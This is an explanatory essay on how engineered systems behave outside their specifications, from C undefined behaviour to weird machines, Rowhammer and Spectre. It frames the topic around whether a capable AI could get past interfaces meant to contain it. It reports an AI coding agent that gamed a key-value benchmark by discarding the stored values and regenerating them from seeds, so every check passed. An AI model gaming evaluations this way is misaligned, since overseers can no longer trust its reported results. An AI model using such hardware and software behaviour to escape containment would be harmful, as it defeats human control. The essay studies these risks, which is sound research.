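# Can AI systems exceed documented interfaces? Unspecified behaviour in software, hardware and safety-critical engineering

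## What does it mean for a system to behave outside its specification?

A specification records what an engineered system must do and under what conditions. Processors, pacemakers and web browsers all have specifications, but none of these describes everything the system can do. A calculator app's specification, for example, covers the arithmetic but not how warm the phone gets while the app runs. Unspecified behaviour is anything a system can do that its specification does not describe. Most of it is harmless, but some has let intruders read secrets or take over machines.

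Unspecified behaviour matters to AI safety because developers plan to control capable AI systems partly by restricting their interfaces. An AI might be allowed to send text through one channel and call a few approved tools, but do nothing else. Some people argue that a sufficiently capable AI could get past any such interface, because every interface runs on a physical machine that can do more than its manual describes. Others reply that careful engineering makes this impractical.

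### The layers of a computer

Suppose someone saves a shopping list in a note-taking program. A programmer wrote that program in a programming language such as C. Processors cannot run C directly, so another program, the compiler, translates it into machine instructions, which are small steps such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. To save the list to disk, the program calls the operating system, the software that shares the machine's memory, disk and processor among programs. The processor carries out the instructions using circuits whose transistors switch currents on and off. Below the circuits is the physics of electric charge, which moves through silicon, leaks a little and gives off heat.

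Each layer has a documented interface, which describes the inputs, outputs and effects that the layer above can rely on. C programmers rely on the standard that defines the language. Compiler writers rely on the instruction set, the published list of a processor's instructions and their effects. Processor designers rely on circuits that treat a high voltage as a 1 and a low voltage as a 0. This lets people mostly ignore anything more than one layer below their own, and nobody could build a modern computer without that separation.

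RISC-V, an open instruction set that began at UC Berkeley, lets programmers write software with little knowledge of the hardware that will run it. RISC-V's *Introduction* presents it as a software interface to many different processors and avoids describing any particular chip. A RISC-V program may run directly on a RISC-V chip, share the chip with other programs while an operating system switches between them, or run on an emulator, a program that imitates a RISC-V processor on a different kind of machine. The documented behaviour is the same in each case, but speed, power use and the pattern of memory traffic differ.

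The general name for this is abstraction, a simplified description of a system that leaves out how the layer below produces its behaviour. The computer scientist Butler Lampson (2020), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, ranks it as the most important idea in computing. He says a good specification describes what a system does but not how. For example, users of a file see a sequence of bytes, while the implementation, the code and hardware that run, contains index blocks, caches and crash-recovery machinery.

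Lampson also defines correctness exactly. A system's state is the values of its variables, and a behaviour is a sequence of steps from one state to the next. If S is the set of visible behaviours that the specification allows, and C is the set that the code can produce, then the code is correct when C ⊆ S, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can visibly do.

The word "visibly" matters because a specification of files has variables for the bytes but usually none for electricity or elapsed time, so it neither allows nor forbids anything about them. Even a specification that includes time can permit behaviour that reveals a secret. Lampson gives the example of a 200-millisecond limit on a response. A password checker under that limit might answer in 10 milliseconds when the first letter is wrong and 20 when it is right. Every answer would meet the specification, but anyone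 who compared the response times could learn the first letter. Lampson's definition excludes rules of the form "the result must not depend on the secret", because they constrain whole sets of behaviours and no single behaviour can break them.

### Four different ways to depart from a specification

People describe several quite different situations as a system going outside its specification. A key-value store, which is software that saves and retrieves values by key, can illustrate them. In Lampson's version, the state s maps keys to values. The action write(key, value) sets s(key) to the value, and read(key) returns s(key).

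The plainest situation is a bug, where the system does something that its specification forbids. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, had AI agents write key-value stores, and one candidate sometimes returned a mangled value when a read overlapped with a write. It happened 3 times in 675 million reads, and ten audits of the code missed it. (Liu and colleagues file this under violations of rules that nobody had written down, which is odd, since their own requirements include "no torn reads".)

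In other cases the specification doesn't mention the behaviour. The same researchers asked for a store with a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The agent produced one that filled all 8 while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting the test. Nobody had written that the store should leave some memory free, because any human engineer would have assumed it. After the researchers added a line about headroom, the same agent left about 15% free.

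Some omissions are deliberate. The RISC-V manual has a section titled "UNSPECIFIED Behaviors and Values", and it lets a processor fetch instructions from memory arbitrarily early, before it is clear that the program will need them. Chip designers use that freedom to make processors faster. The C standard goes further. It places no requirement on the result of certain operations, and calls this undefined behaviour.

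A chip can match its instruction set perfectly and still have physical behaviour that the instruction set does not describe. For example, it can draw slightly more power for some data than for others. This creates a side channel, a physical or timing effect that carries information the documented interface does not. A stored 0 can also become a 1 without an instruction to change it, which engineers call a bit flip. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note that proofs about digital designs do not cover power, temperature or manufacturing variation unless someone adds models of them.

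Only the bug makes the system wrong. Lampson quotes the security researcher Gary McGraw, "Without a specification, a system cannot be wrong, it can only be surprising." A supplier could truthfully say that the program that uses too much memory, the processor that fetches data early and the power supply that leaks information all meet their specifications, but this would not reassure anyone relying on those specifications for protection.

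### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel and colleagues have a framework for saying where the surprise comes from. The people responsible for a system want something from it, and this is their intent, I. Intent lives in people's heads, so they write down requirements, R. The system will run in the real world, W. Nobody can test it against the whole world, so engineers settle on an environment model, M: the assumptions about hardware, inputs and surroundings under which they test the system or prove it correct. An evaluator E, which might be a test suite or a mathematical proof, accepts or rejects an implementation P. The programmer, or the AI agent, keeps revising P until

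E(P, R, M) = pass.

The requirement gap is the difference between I and R. It can come from an omission, as with the headroom, or from ambiguity. An instruction to prioritise VIP traffic may mean one thing to the networking team and another to the billing team. Requirements can also conflict. People change their minds, and often they discover what they want only when they see the system do something else.

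The model gap is the difference between M and W. A test may replace an online service with a stand-in that lacks the real service's rate limit. A proof that data survive a crash may assume that the disk saves data at times when the real disk does not.

Now suppose the evaluator is perfect. What it establishes is:

for every execution that M admits, P satisfies R.

What people wanted to know is:

for every execution in W, P satisfies I.

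Getting from one to the other requires assuming that M represents every condition in W that could affect the outcome, and that whatever satisfies R also satisfies I. Testing P more thoroughly against R under M supports neither assumption, because both concern how R and M relate to things outside the test. A formal proof has the same limit. Engineers can enlarge M, but the larger M may still omit conditions that matter. They can also try the system in the real world, but only under the conditions that happen to occur, and those change. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs well on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it less memory. They trace the point about models to a 1985 paper by Brian Cantwell Smith.

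Ordinary incomplete testing is a separate and more tractable problem, in which P breaks R under conditions that M does admit, but the tests miss it. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap, and a sound proof can close it.

The argument has exceptions. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and must output (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 possible input pairs. If only the sum matters and the circuit's logic gates behave ideally, the requirement and the model are both complete. If the circuit's timing, heat or response to faults also matters, there are gaps again. More importantly, the conclusion is only that nobody can generally *certify* that the gaps are closed in an open and changing world. It does not follow that every system has a gap that matters, still less one that somebody could find.

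### The key-value store that kept no values

Liu and colleagues encountered both gaps with Jitskit, a pipeline in which AI agents design, write and revise an entire key-value store for one stated purpose. They chose key-value stores partly because the correctness check, that a read returns the last value written, looked too simple to cheat.

One run made no progress for about 12 rounds, then its throughput (operations per second) jumped roughly sixfold. A human reviewer found this suspicious, read the code, and discovered a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handled reads. The test data came from YCSB, a standard benchmark for key-value stores, which computes each value from its key and a small seed. The agent's store kept a 16-byte seed for each key, discarded the value, and recomputed it at every read. Every check passed because the recomputed values were correct.

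A sample specification in the paper by Liu and colleagues calls for 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes, with a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. The seeds for that many keys take up 4 gigabytes, so the store can keep them all in memory and avoid slow disk access. But it is useless to actual customers, because no formula can regenerate real data such as a customer's address.

Krentsel and colleagues find a requirement gap, because nobody had told the agent to preserve arbitrary information from clients, and a model gap, because the test data were predictable and real data are not. Writing the missing requirement closes the first gap. Mixing fresh hidden randomness into the test values on each run closes the second, because the store then cannot recompute them.

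The part of this diagnosis about requirements is debatable. The printed requirements include the rule that a read returns the last value written, and in Lampson's formal version the rule applies to every possible value. On that reading, the store broke its specification, and predictable test data hid the breach. The diagnosis by Krentsel and colleagues works if R is read together with M, because the store did follow the rule for the values the benchmark could produce. On either reading, more tests with the same kind of data would have found nothing.

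### Hyrum's law

Users, and not only builders, constantly rely on behaviour that no document promises. Hyrum's Law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, describes this. As *Software Engineering at Google* puts it, once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

The book's example is the hash table, a structure that stores each item at a position computed from the item itself. If a program puts five words into a hash table and prints them, they come out in a jumbled order. Most programmers know they shouldn't rely on this order, but some write code that does, often without realising, and that code breaks when somebody improves the hash table. Several programming languages now shuffle the order on purpose to stop programmers relying on it. Google reports that some code uses the shuffled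 order as a source of random numbers, so removing the shuffling would break that code too.

In *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, eaftan writes that clients will depend on such details however large the warning in the documentation, then raises the reply that these users violated the specification and have only themselves to blame. The reply may be fair about blame, but the users still depend on those details.

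Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb from long experience with very large codebases, and nobody has checked whether "all" behaviours have users. It also covers only what users can observe during ordinary work, most of which is harmless. Still, it is good evidence that people find and use undocumented behaviour without looking for it.

### Accident, search and purpose

An AI system can also encounter unspecified behaviour by accident. The agent that filled its whole memory budget was doing its job when it hit an unstated limit. With enough AI-written software, such accidents are bound to be common, but they are little evidence of what an AI could do to a system designed to resist it.

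Search is different because it can select for behaviour outside the specification. It tries many candidates and keeps whichever scores best, so if exploiting an omission in the specification raises the score, candidates that exploit it survive. This can happen even when the process doesn't distinguish documented from undocumented behaviour. Krentsel and colleagues call the result reward hacking when an evaluator accepts it against the stakeholders' intent, and they stress that it requires neither deception nor intent to evade evaluation.

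To use unspecified behaviour on purpose, an AI would have to represent what the interface guarantees, work out that the underlying machine can do something else, and choose to use that as a means to an end. If this breaks a property that the designers meant the system to keep, the input or program that breaks it is an exploit. The seed-keeping store falls somewhere between search and deliberate use. Liu and colleagues write that the agent had noticed the pattern in the benchmark's values, which is more than blind trial and error. It is much harder to tell whether the agent also recognised that a store is supposed to hold the data it is given.

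These differences affect how widely the evidence applies. Jitskit's agents received a throughput figure after every round, so they could see a partial improvement immediately and build on it in the next attempt. An interface built to contain an AI need not provide such a score, and a failed attempt may set off an alarm. It is generally accepted that every real computer has unspecified behaviour. The dispute is over whether an AI could find some that defeats an interface whose builders expected the attempt, within the number of tries they allow.

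## How does software come to do things nobody specified?

Some behaviour is left unspecified on purpose. C is the best example, because its standard leaves many results open and so much software is written in it, including the Linux kernel and the encryption library OpenSSL. Other unspecified behaviour appears only after an error, when a program keeps running on data that make no sense, and attackers use both kinds.

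### What the C standard leaves open

The C standard sorts most of the results it leaves open into three categories. A result is implementation-defined when compiler developers may choose it but must document their choice. *C Standard Terms for Behaviour* quotes the standard's example, which is what happens to the highest bit when a program shifts a signed number right. The manual for GCC, a widely used free compiler, documents such choices in the chapter *C Implementation-Defined Behavior*.

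In the standard's narrower sense, a result is unspecified when the standard allows two or more possibilities and the compiler can pick any of them without documenting the choice. In the call f(a(), b()), for example, either a or b may run first.

Undefined behaviour, where the standard requires nothing, is more drastic. An example is writing to position 42 of a five-element array. Chris Lattner, the LLVM compiler's main author, explains in *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (LLVM Project Blog, 2011) that the standard allows a compiler to respond with code that formats the hard drive.

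One reason a standard would allow this is that machines differ. Lattner gives the example of shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places, which leaves the number unchanged on x86 processors but produces zero on PowerPC. If C required either answer, compilers for the other processor would have to add an instruction to every such shift. Another reason is that checking takes extra work. Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft from the C committee's study group, notes that C cannot define what happens at position 42 unless something detects that 42 is out of range. That would require a test before each access and a record of every array's length. Svoboda calls it a misconception that all undefined behaviour comes from oversights or from the committee's failure to agree.

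### A check that the compiler may delete

Suppose a program keeps a length x in a signed 32-bit integer, whose largest possible value is 2,147,483,647, and needs to add 100 to it. The programmer worries that a hostile user will supply an enormous x, and writes a check:

`if (x + 100 < x) reject();`

This looks sensible on ordinary hardware. If x is 2,147,483,600, the true sum doesn't fit in 32 bits, and the processor's addition wraps around to −2,147,483,596. That is less than x, so the program rejects the request.

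But signed overflow is undefined in C, which permits the following argument:

1. If x is at most 2,147,483,547, the sum fits. Then x + 100 is greater than x, and the condition is false.
2. If x is larger, the addition overflows. The standard places no requirement on what happens, so the compiler may treat the condition as false here too.
3. The condition is therefore false for every x, and the compiler may delete the check.

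The program now accepts the huge x, adds 100 and may continue with a length of about minus two billion. The programmer should have written `if (x > 2147483647 - 100)`, which makes the same check without overflowing.

Compiler writers wanted faster loops, and the removal of safety checks was an unintended side effect. Lattner gives the example of a loop that counts i up from 0 for as long as i ≤ N. If overflow cannot happen, the loop runs exactly N + 1 times, and the compiler can use that number to speed it up. If i wrapped around on overflow, the loop would never end when N was the largest value i can hold, and the compiler would have to allow for that. GCC and LLVM's C compiler have a switch that makes signed overflow wrap, but programmers who use it lose some of these optimisations.

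*A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of six checks of this sort on 12 compilers. The compilers commonly deleted them, and a version of GCC from 2001 already removed `x + 100 < x`. Some compilers deleted checks even at optimisation level zero, which should in principle turn all optimisation off, but deletion more often happens only at higher levels. As Svoboda notes, programmers tend to use lower levels during development, so their tests can pass while the version customers receive has lost the check.

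Wang and colleagues also built a tool, Stack, to find such code. Stack optimises a program twice, once under the rules that many programmers believe C has (arithmetic wraps around, and a null pointer is address zero) and once under the real rules. If Stack removes a piece of code only under the real rules, the programmer probably misunderstood the language. Stack found 161 previously unknown bugs in widely used systems, and the developers confirmed and fixed them. These programmers had what the previous section calls a model gap, because they wrote their code for rules that C doesn't have.

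### The Linux kernel's missing check

In 2009 a deletion of this kind created a security vulnerability in the Linux kernel. A driver for virtual network devices received a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. The pointer could be null, meaning that it pointed to nothing, but the driver read a value from the address before checking for this. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so GCC treated the pointer as valid from the first read onwards and deleted the check.

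Usually this did no harm, because the kernel forbids access to address zero, so the read itself would fail. But Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker who made that address accessible could get past the read. The check would have stopped the driver at that point, but without it the driver wrote to an address based on what it had read, and the attacker could gain control of the machine.

Zdrnja (2009) wrote in *A new fascinating Linux kernel vulnerability* that almost everyone auditing the source code would have missed the problem, because the check was there. Readers commented that the code was wrong anyway, because the check came too late. Brad Spengler, who published the exploit, added that developers had already fixed the bug without realising it was a security problem. Kernel developers have since adopted a compiler switch that keeps such checks.

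People have argued for years about whose fault this is. *C compilers may silently discard some wraparound checks* (CERT/CC, 2008) warned about GCC and suggested using older versions, among other remedies. *GCC vs. CERT* replied that all popular optimising compilers did the same, although Intel had told CERT that it couldn't get its own compiler to do it. *undefined behavior in c is a reading error* (2021) blames compiler writers for misreading the standard, and cites the committee's 1999 rationale, which describes undefined behaviour as a licence not to catch errors that are hard to diagnose. Svoboda defends the prevailing reading as a contract in which the programmer promises that undefined behaviour will never occur and gets faster code in return. Settling the argument would not help people who rely on the compiled program, because it lacks the check either way.

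### Weird machines

A missing check lets a program enter a state that its author never considered. Thomas Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a theory of what an attacker can do from such a state. Exploit writers had known most of the ideas for years but had rarely written them down precisely.

Dullien starts from the machine that the developer wanted. Real programs run in finite memory, so in principle one can describe any of them as a finite state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The intended finite state machine is

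θ = (Q, i, F, Σ, Δ, δ, σ).

Q is the set of states, i is the starting state and F is the set of final states. Σ and Δ are the possible inputs and outputs. For each state and input, δ gives the next state and σ gives the output. This machine has no bugs by definition, since it is whatever the developer meant to build. Dullien uses it as the specification for judging the real program.

The developer has only a general-purpose computer, so he or she writes a program that imitates the intended machine. The computer has far more states than the intended machine, because its memory can hold any pattern of bits. Dullien divides them into three groups:

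- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step, and leads to a sane state whatever the user sends next.
- A weird state is any other state. It has no meaning in terms of the intended machine.

A computer can enter a weird state through a programming mistake, a damaged copy of the program or a hardware fault. The program usually has no way to detect this, so it keeps applying its ordinary steps to data they weren't designed for. Each step usually leads to another weird state, and the user's inputs affect which one. The inputs then act as instructions for a computer that nobody meant to build, which Dullien calls the weird machine.

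Exploitation then has an exact meaning. The attacker chooses a sane starting state, gets the computer into a weird state, and sends an exploit, meaning inputs that program the weird machine to break a security property of the intended machine.

This machine is awkward to program because its instructions are side effects of somebody else's code, and the attacker has to work out what they do. Nobody knows in advance how much it can compute, so defenders often misjudge it. Dullien mentions flaws in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server that many experts thought useless to attackers until somebody exploited them.

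### One program written two ways

Dullien's worked example is a small server that stores secrets. A user sends a password p and a secret s, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If p is new, the server stores the pair, up to a limit of 5,000. If p is already stored, the server prints the stored secret and deletes the pair. To get a secret back, the user sends its password with any nonzero number.

The server is secure if no attacker can do better than guessing. An attacker uses the server for a while, a defender stores a random pair, and the attacker then tries to obtain the defender's secret. If the attacker sends n inputs in total, the probability of success must be at most n/2³². For a million inputs, that is about 1 in 4,300.

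Dullien then lets the attacker pause the server once, at any moment, and flip any single bit in its memory except in seven protected cells.

He writes two versions of the server. One stores the pairs in a flat array and searches it from the beginning to find a password or an empty slot. The other uses linked lists, which are faster to search. Each block of three cells holds a password, a secret and the address of the next block. One list contains the blocks in use, and another contains the free ones.

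The linked-list version falls to one flipped bit. The attacker first stores and retrieves a few pairs, so that one of the attacker's own blocks sits just before the defender's in memory. Then the attacker flips a bit in the link to that block, which raises the address from 6 to 7. The server now reads the block one cell too late:

| Cell | What it holds | How the server now treats it |
|---|---|---|
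| 6 | Attacker's password | Skipped |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 8 | Link to another block | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Link to another block |

The attacker sends the number in cell 7, which the attacker chose. The server finds a match, prints cell 8 and returns the supposed block to the free list by writing 12, the address of the next free block, into cell 9, which it treats as a link. Cell 9 holds the defender's password, so the password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the defender's secret.

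Throughout the attack, the server runs only its own instructions, in an order its code allows. Control-flow integrity, a popular family of defences, would therefore not stop the attack, because it works by preventing attackers from making a program run instructions in an order its code does not allow.

Dullien proves that flipping a bit gives an attacker almost no advantage against the flat array. He goes through what a flipped bit can do and shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same outputs by sending some extra inputs.

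If a flip changes one bit of a stored password, an attacker who knows the original password could have made the same change without the flip, by retrieving the pair and storing it again under the changed password. Putting it back in the same slot might mean filling up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and emptying them afterwards, which takes up to 9,998 inputs. An attacker who doesn't know the original password knows no more about the changed one.

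Some flips produce weird states. For example, two pairs might end up with the same password, or a stored secret might become zero. *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016), the slides of a talk, also describes flips that put a stray number into an empty slot. The server may then behave oddly, perhaps by printing a zero, but it returns to a sane state without helping the attacker get the defender's secret.

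So the flip helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra inputs would, which is roughly 1 chance in 430,000. Dullien says the advantage is less than one bit, meaning that the flip cannot double the attacker's chances. The argument supports this only for attacks of at least 10,000 inputs, but the chances are tiny in any case. The proof assumes that the flat-array server is secure when nobody flips a bit, and readers have to check the list of possible flips against the 45-line program themselves.

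The difference between the two versions seems to be indirection, where one memory cell holds the location of another. In the flat array, each number is a password to compare or a secret to print, so an error in one number doesn't affect the others. In the linked list, one wrong link changed the meaning of the cells after it. Dullien offers this as a direction for research and has no general theorem about it. Indirection would be hard to give up, since nearly all large programs are full of links.

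He also distinguishes provably correct programs from unexploitable ones. A provably correct program cannot enter a weird state through software alone. An unexploitable program may enter weird states, but any that a given attacker can reach are harmless. The linked-list server could be provably correct and still be exploited by an attacker who can flip a bit in the hardware.

How much this helps defenders is debatable. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes exploitability as a deep property of computing systems. On this view, a programmer's mistake is only one of many ways to reach the weird machine, and fixing it leaves the others. If the claim covers every possible program, the flat-array program is a counterexample, but it is only 45 lines long and Dullien's proof covers only a single flipped bit. Dullien thinks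 unexploitable programs are the exception when attackers have enough time to prepare an exploit.

Dullien is sceptical of defences that block a single technique, because an attacker who finds a way around one can often reuse that workaround against the same target. He prefers defences that detect corrupted memory and stop the program at once. These leave the attacker fewer steps in which to program the weird machine, and defenders can notice the sudden crash.

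### Input formats that are too complicated

The idea of a weird machine predates Dullien's paper. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk and lists early work by Sergey Bratus and colleagues, who found weird machines in places such as the metadata of program files. Several of them also developed language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which focuses on how hostile inputs first put a program into a weird state.

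A program that accepts input has to separate valid inputs from invalid ones. Computer scientists call this recognising a formal language, where the language is the set of all valid inputs. Programmers often do this without realising it, and scatter the checks throughout the code. An input that the checks miss can put the program into states nobody planned. LangSec researchers regard a working exploit as a proof by construction that the program can perform a computation people trusted it not to perform.

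Some input formats are harder to recognise than others. A date such as 2026-12-05 belongs to a regular language, which a machine with a small fixed memory can check from left to right. Nested brackets need a context-free language, and the machine also needs a stack to track which brackets are still open. In the hardest formats, the input is itself a program in a general-purpose language. No method can decide for every such program whether it will do something harmful, because that method would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable task of telling whether an arbitrary program ever stops. According to a synopsis from Dartmouth, there is "no 80/20 engineering solution to the Halting Problem."

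Complicated formats also cause trouble when two programs must interpret a message in the same way. A firewall might read a message as harmless while the server behind it reads the same bytes as a command. Engineers can check whether two recognisers agree for regular languages and the simpler context-free ones, but the problem is undecidable in general for more complex languages.

LangSec's remedy is to keep formats regular or context-free, and to automatically generate the code that recognises them. This is good advice, but the impossibility results rule out only a method that works for every possible input. A program can still reject whatever it cannot easily verify, although it will then reject some harmless inputs too.

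A simple input format is also not enough by itself. Dullien's server accepts only pairs of 32-bit numbers, yet an attacker can still extract the secret from the linked-list version after one bit is flipped. LangSec closes a common route into weird states, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do after reaching one by another route.

### What memory-safe languages remove and what they leave

Many weird states begin with memory corruption, when a program writes outside an array or uses memory it has already freed. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent this in ordinary code. If a Java program tries to write to position 42 of a five-element array, the write fails with an error. Java also clears new variables before use and doesn't let programmers treat an arbitrary number as an address. Much of Rust's protection comes from rules the compiler enforces before the program runs.

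C programs can have some of this protection too. Svoboda stresses that the C standard permits compilers to add checks, and tools such as Valgrind detect many memory errors while a program runs. These tools slow the program considerably, so programmers mostly use them during development and ship it without them.

The C committee is also trying to reduce the amount of undefined behaviour in the language. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026) reviews the 221 kinds that the current standard lists, plus a few that the list misses. By August 2026 the committee had voted to remove 45 of them from the next version, mostly the easy ones. For instance, a source file that doesn't end with a newline will no longer have undefined behaviour. Signed overflow is still on the list, and Uecker suggests that it should stop the program. Many of the memory errors, including the use of memory after a program has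 released it, are difficult or computationally demanding to detect without breaking compatibility with existing compiled code. Uecker expects them to need new annotations or a memory-safe mode that programmers would have to switch on. C++ is at an earlier stage. *One of the best C++29 features is already available?* (Weller, 2026) reports that the next C++ standard will gain an annex intended to list all the known explicit cases in one place.

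Switching entirely to memory-safe languages would still leave much unspecified behaviour. In Java, adding 100 to 2,147,483,600 has a defined result, −2,147,483,596. The compiler can no longer delete the programmer's overflow check, but a programmer who forgets the check when calculating a length can still get a negative one.

Memory safety would not necessarily have protected the linked-list server either. A programmer could write it in Java or Rust with one large array, using positions in the array as links. Changing a link from 6 to 7 would then pass every bounds check, because 7 is a valid position in the array. The language does not enforce the program's own rule that blocks begin only at multiples of three.

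Memory-safe programs still depend on code that the language does not protect. Rust has an "unsafe" mode for operations that the compiler cannot check, and memory-safe programs usually run on operating systems written largely in C. The guarantees also depend on a correct compiler and on hardware that stores bits faithfully. They do not ensure that a program does what it is meant to do. An AI agent could use a memory-safe language to write a key-value store that has no memory errors but keeps no values.

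## How does hardware depart from its documentation?

Dullien assumed that the attacker of his secret-storing server could flip one bit, but on many real machines an attacker can flip bits just by reading memory. Other hardware effects leak data, and some chips have instructions or control registers that no public manual lists. The access an attacker first needs to use these effects ranges from control of one ordinary program to control of the whole host computer. This matters a great deal if the attacker is an AI that starts with only a text channel.

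### Flipping bits by reading memory

A computer's main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any bit in it. The charge leaks, so the system recharges every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Programmers can ignore all this because, according to the documented interface, memory keeps whatever a program stores there.

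But opening a row also drains a little charge from the rows beside it. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, bits in a neighbouring row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. In *RowHammer*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) summarise the 2014 study in which they first described it. They tested 129 memory modules from 2008 to 2014 and found flips in 110 of them, including every module from 2012 and 2013. As few as 139,000 openings could flip a bit, far below the roughly 1.16 million that their test equipment could fit between refreshes by opening a row every 55 nanoseconds.

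A control experiment on ordinary computers compared two programs that read memory but never wrote to it. Alternating between two rows caused thousands of bit flips on Intel machines, while repeatedly reading a single address caused none because the memory controller kept that row open and never had to reopen it.

Processors normally stop one program from touching another's memory. Rowhammer gets around this because the attacking program reads only memory it is allowed to read. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Dullien, who also wrote the theory of weird machines, used it to take over a computer from an ordinary program. One of their targets was the page tables, where the operating system records which physical memory each program may use. A flipped bit in the right entry can give a program write access to a page table, and the program can then grant itself access to the rest of memory.

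Kim and colleagues proposed a cheap defence. Whenever a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability p, choosing between them at random. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no such refresh during N openings is

(1 − p/2)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, the probability that hammering succeeds within one refresh interval is about 2 × 10⁻²². A year contains roughly 490 million refresh intervals, so a year of nonstop hammering would succeed with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, which matches the figure Kim and colleagues give. They put the average slowdown at 0.2%.

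N has fallen as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory measurements of 10,000 openings for DDR4, the previous generation of PC memory, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, its low-power relative. With p still at 0.001, 4,800 openings would pass without an extra refresh about 9% of the time. Raising p to 0.02 would restore most of the safety margin but require 20 times as many extra refreshes.

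Manufacturers mostly chose another defence, which counts how often programs open a few suspicious rows and refreshes the neighbours of the busiest. Attackers learned to open so many decoy rows that the counters missed the rows they were really using. DDR5, the current generation of memory, resisted much better at first. The earliest successful attack worked on only 1 of 10 modules, according to *TFL* (2026), a paper about bit flips in language models. Then Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested and took full control of a standard PC in as little as 109 seconds.

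All 15 devices came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix. The researchers told the trade publication SecurityWeek that reverse engineering every manufacturer's defence would take too much work, and that nobody should assume the others' devices are safe. Tripling the refresh rate stops Phoenix, with an overhead of 8.4%. Counting how often each row is opened is a more thorough remedy. An industry standard for this exists, but Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that current DDR5 systems don't support it.

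Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues caused only 8 bit flips across four sections of an Nvidia A6000's memory, but one flip was enough to cut an image-recognition network's accuracy by 56 to 80%. Such networks often store their weights as 16-bit numbers, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent can multiply a small weight by 65,536.

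A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, raised the rate of bit flips on the same model of GPU from 16 per gigabyte to 114,488, and reached 377,552 on an A5000. Most of the improvement came from learning when the GPU merges repeated memory requests and how often the memory's own defence acts, neither of which Nvidia or the memory makers had documented. The new attack also defeated the error-correcting memory that Nvidia had recommended as protection. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that a takeover took 1.1 minutes and would have taken 21.9 hours with the old access patterns. Neither Nvidia nor the researchers saw flips in the stacked memory used in data-centre GPUs.

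To use Rowhammer, an attacker usually has to run a program on the target machine. Researchers have also done it from JavaScript on a web page and over a network, and *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack from a device plugged into a USB-C port. The GPU attacks require permission to run programs on the GPU. OSG (2026), a security notice for research computing centres, repeats Nvidia's advice that isolating the GPU from the host's memory can block or greatly limit a takeover of the host, although *GPUThor* (Lin and colleagues) assumes that this isolation is on.

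Attackers also need to know which addresses are physically next to each other, and chip makers keep this secret. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, measured how much of an obstacle this is by handing out thousands of USB sticks with automatic testing software. They got results from 822 computers. The software worked out the memory layout on 45% of them and flipped bits on 11%. In earlier laboratory studies, 18% to 100% of the modules tested were vulnerable. The true share of vulnerable computers among the 822 may be higher than 11%, because the software had no tool made for DDR5.

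No real attack seems to have used any of this. In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no case outside academia, 11 years after the first Rowhammer paper. Researchers still argue about how practical the technique is.

### What the processor leaves behind

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading from it takes a few nanoseconds, while reading from main memory takes around 60. The instruction set specifies which value the program gets but usually not how long the read takes. Programs that share a cache can therefore learn something about each other by timing their own reads.

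Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, combine this with a technique that makes processors fast. A program may check that a position lies inside an array before reading from it. If the array's length has to come from slow main memory, the processor predicts from past results that the check will pass and starts the read before the length arrives. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and continues as if it had never started the read.

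This is called speculative execution. The discarded steps change nothing that the instruction set describes, but they do leave a trace in the cache. If they read a secret byte and used it to pick one of 256 memory locations to read next, that location is now in the cache and the other 255 probably aren't. An attacker who can tell by timing which location is cached knows the byte. Spectre works this way, and it affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

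Meltdown mostly affected Intel processors. On these, speculative steps could use data from the operating system's private memory before the permission check took effect, and researchers used this to read that memory at around 500 kilobytes per second. Operating systems soon stopped keeping most of their memory within reach of ordinary programs, and later chips fixed the hardware. Spectre has been much harder to eliminate because it exploits guesses that the processor is designed to make.

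These processors were correct by Lampson's definition, as long as "visible" behaviour excludes timing. In its first public statement, Intel rejected reports that blamed a "bug" or a "flaw", but this did little to reassure customers.

An attacker must run code on the same processor as the victim, or at least be able to trigger and time the victim's code. For Spectre, the victim's program must also contain a suitable sequence of instructions. In 2021, a working Spectre exploit from a commercial security-testing kit turned up on a public malware-scanning site. This is the clearest sign of interest outside research, but it is much weaker evidence than a confirmed attack.

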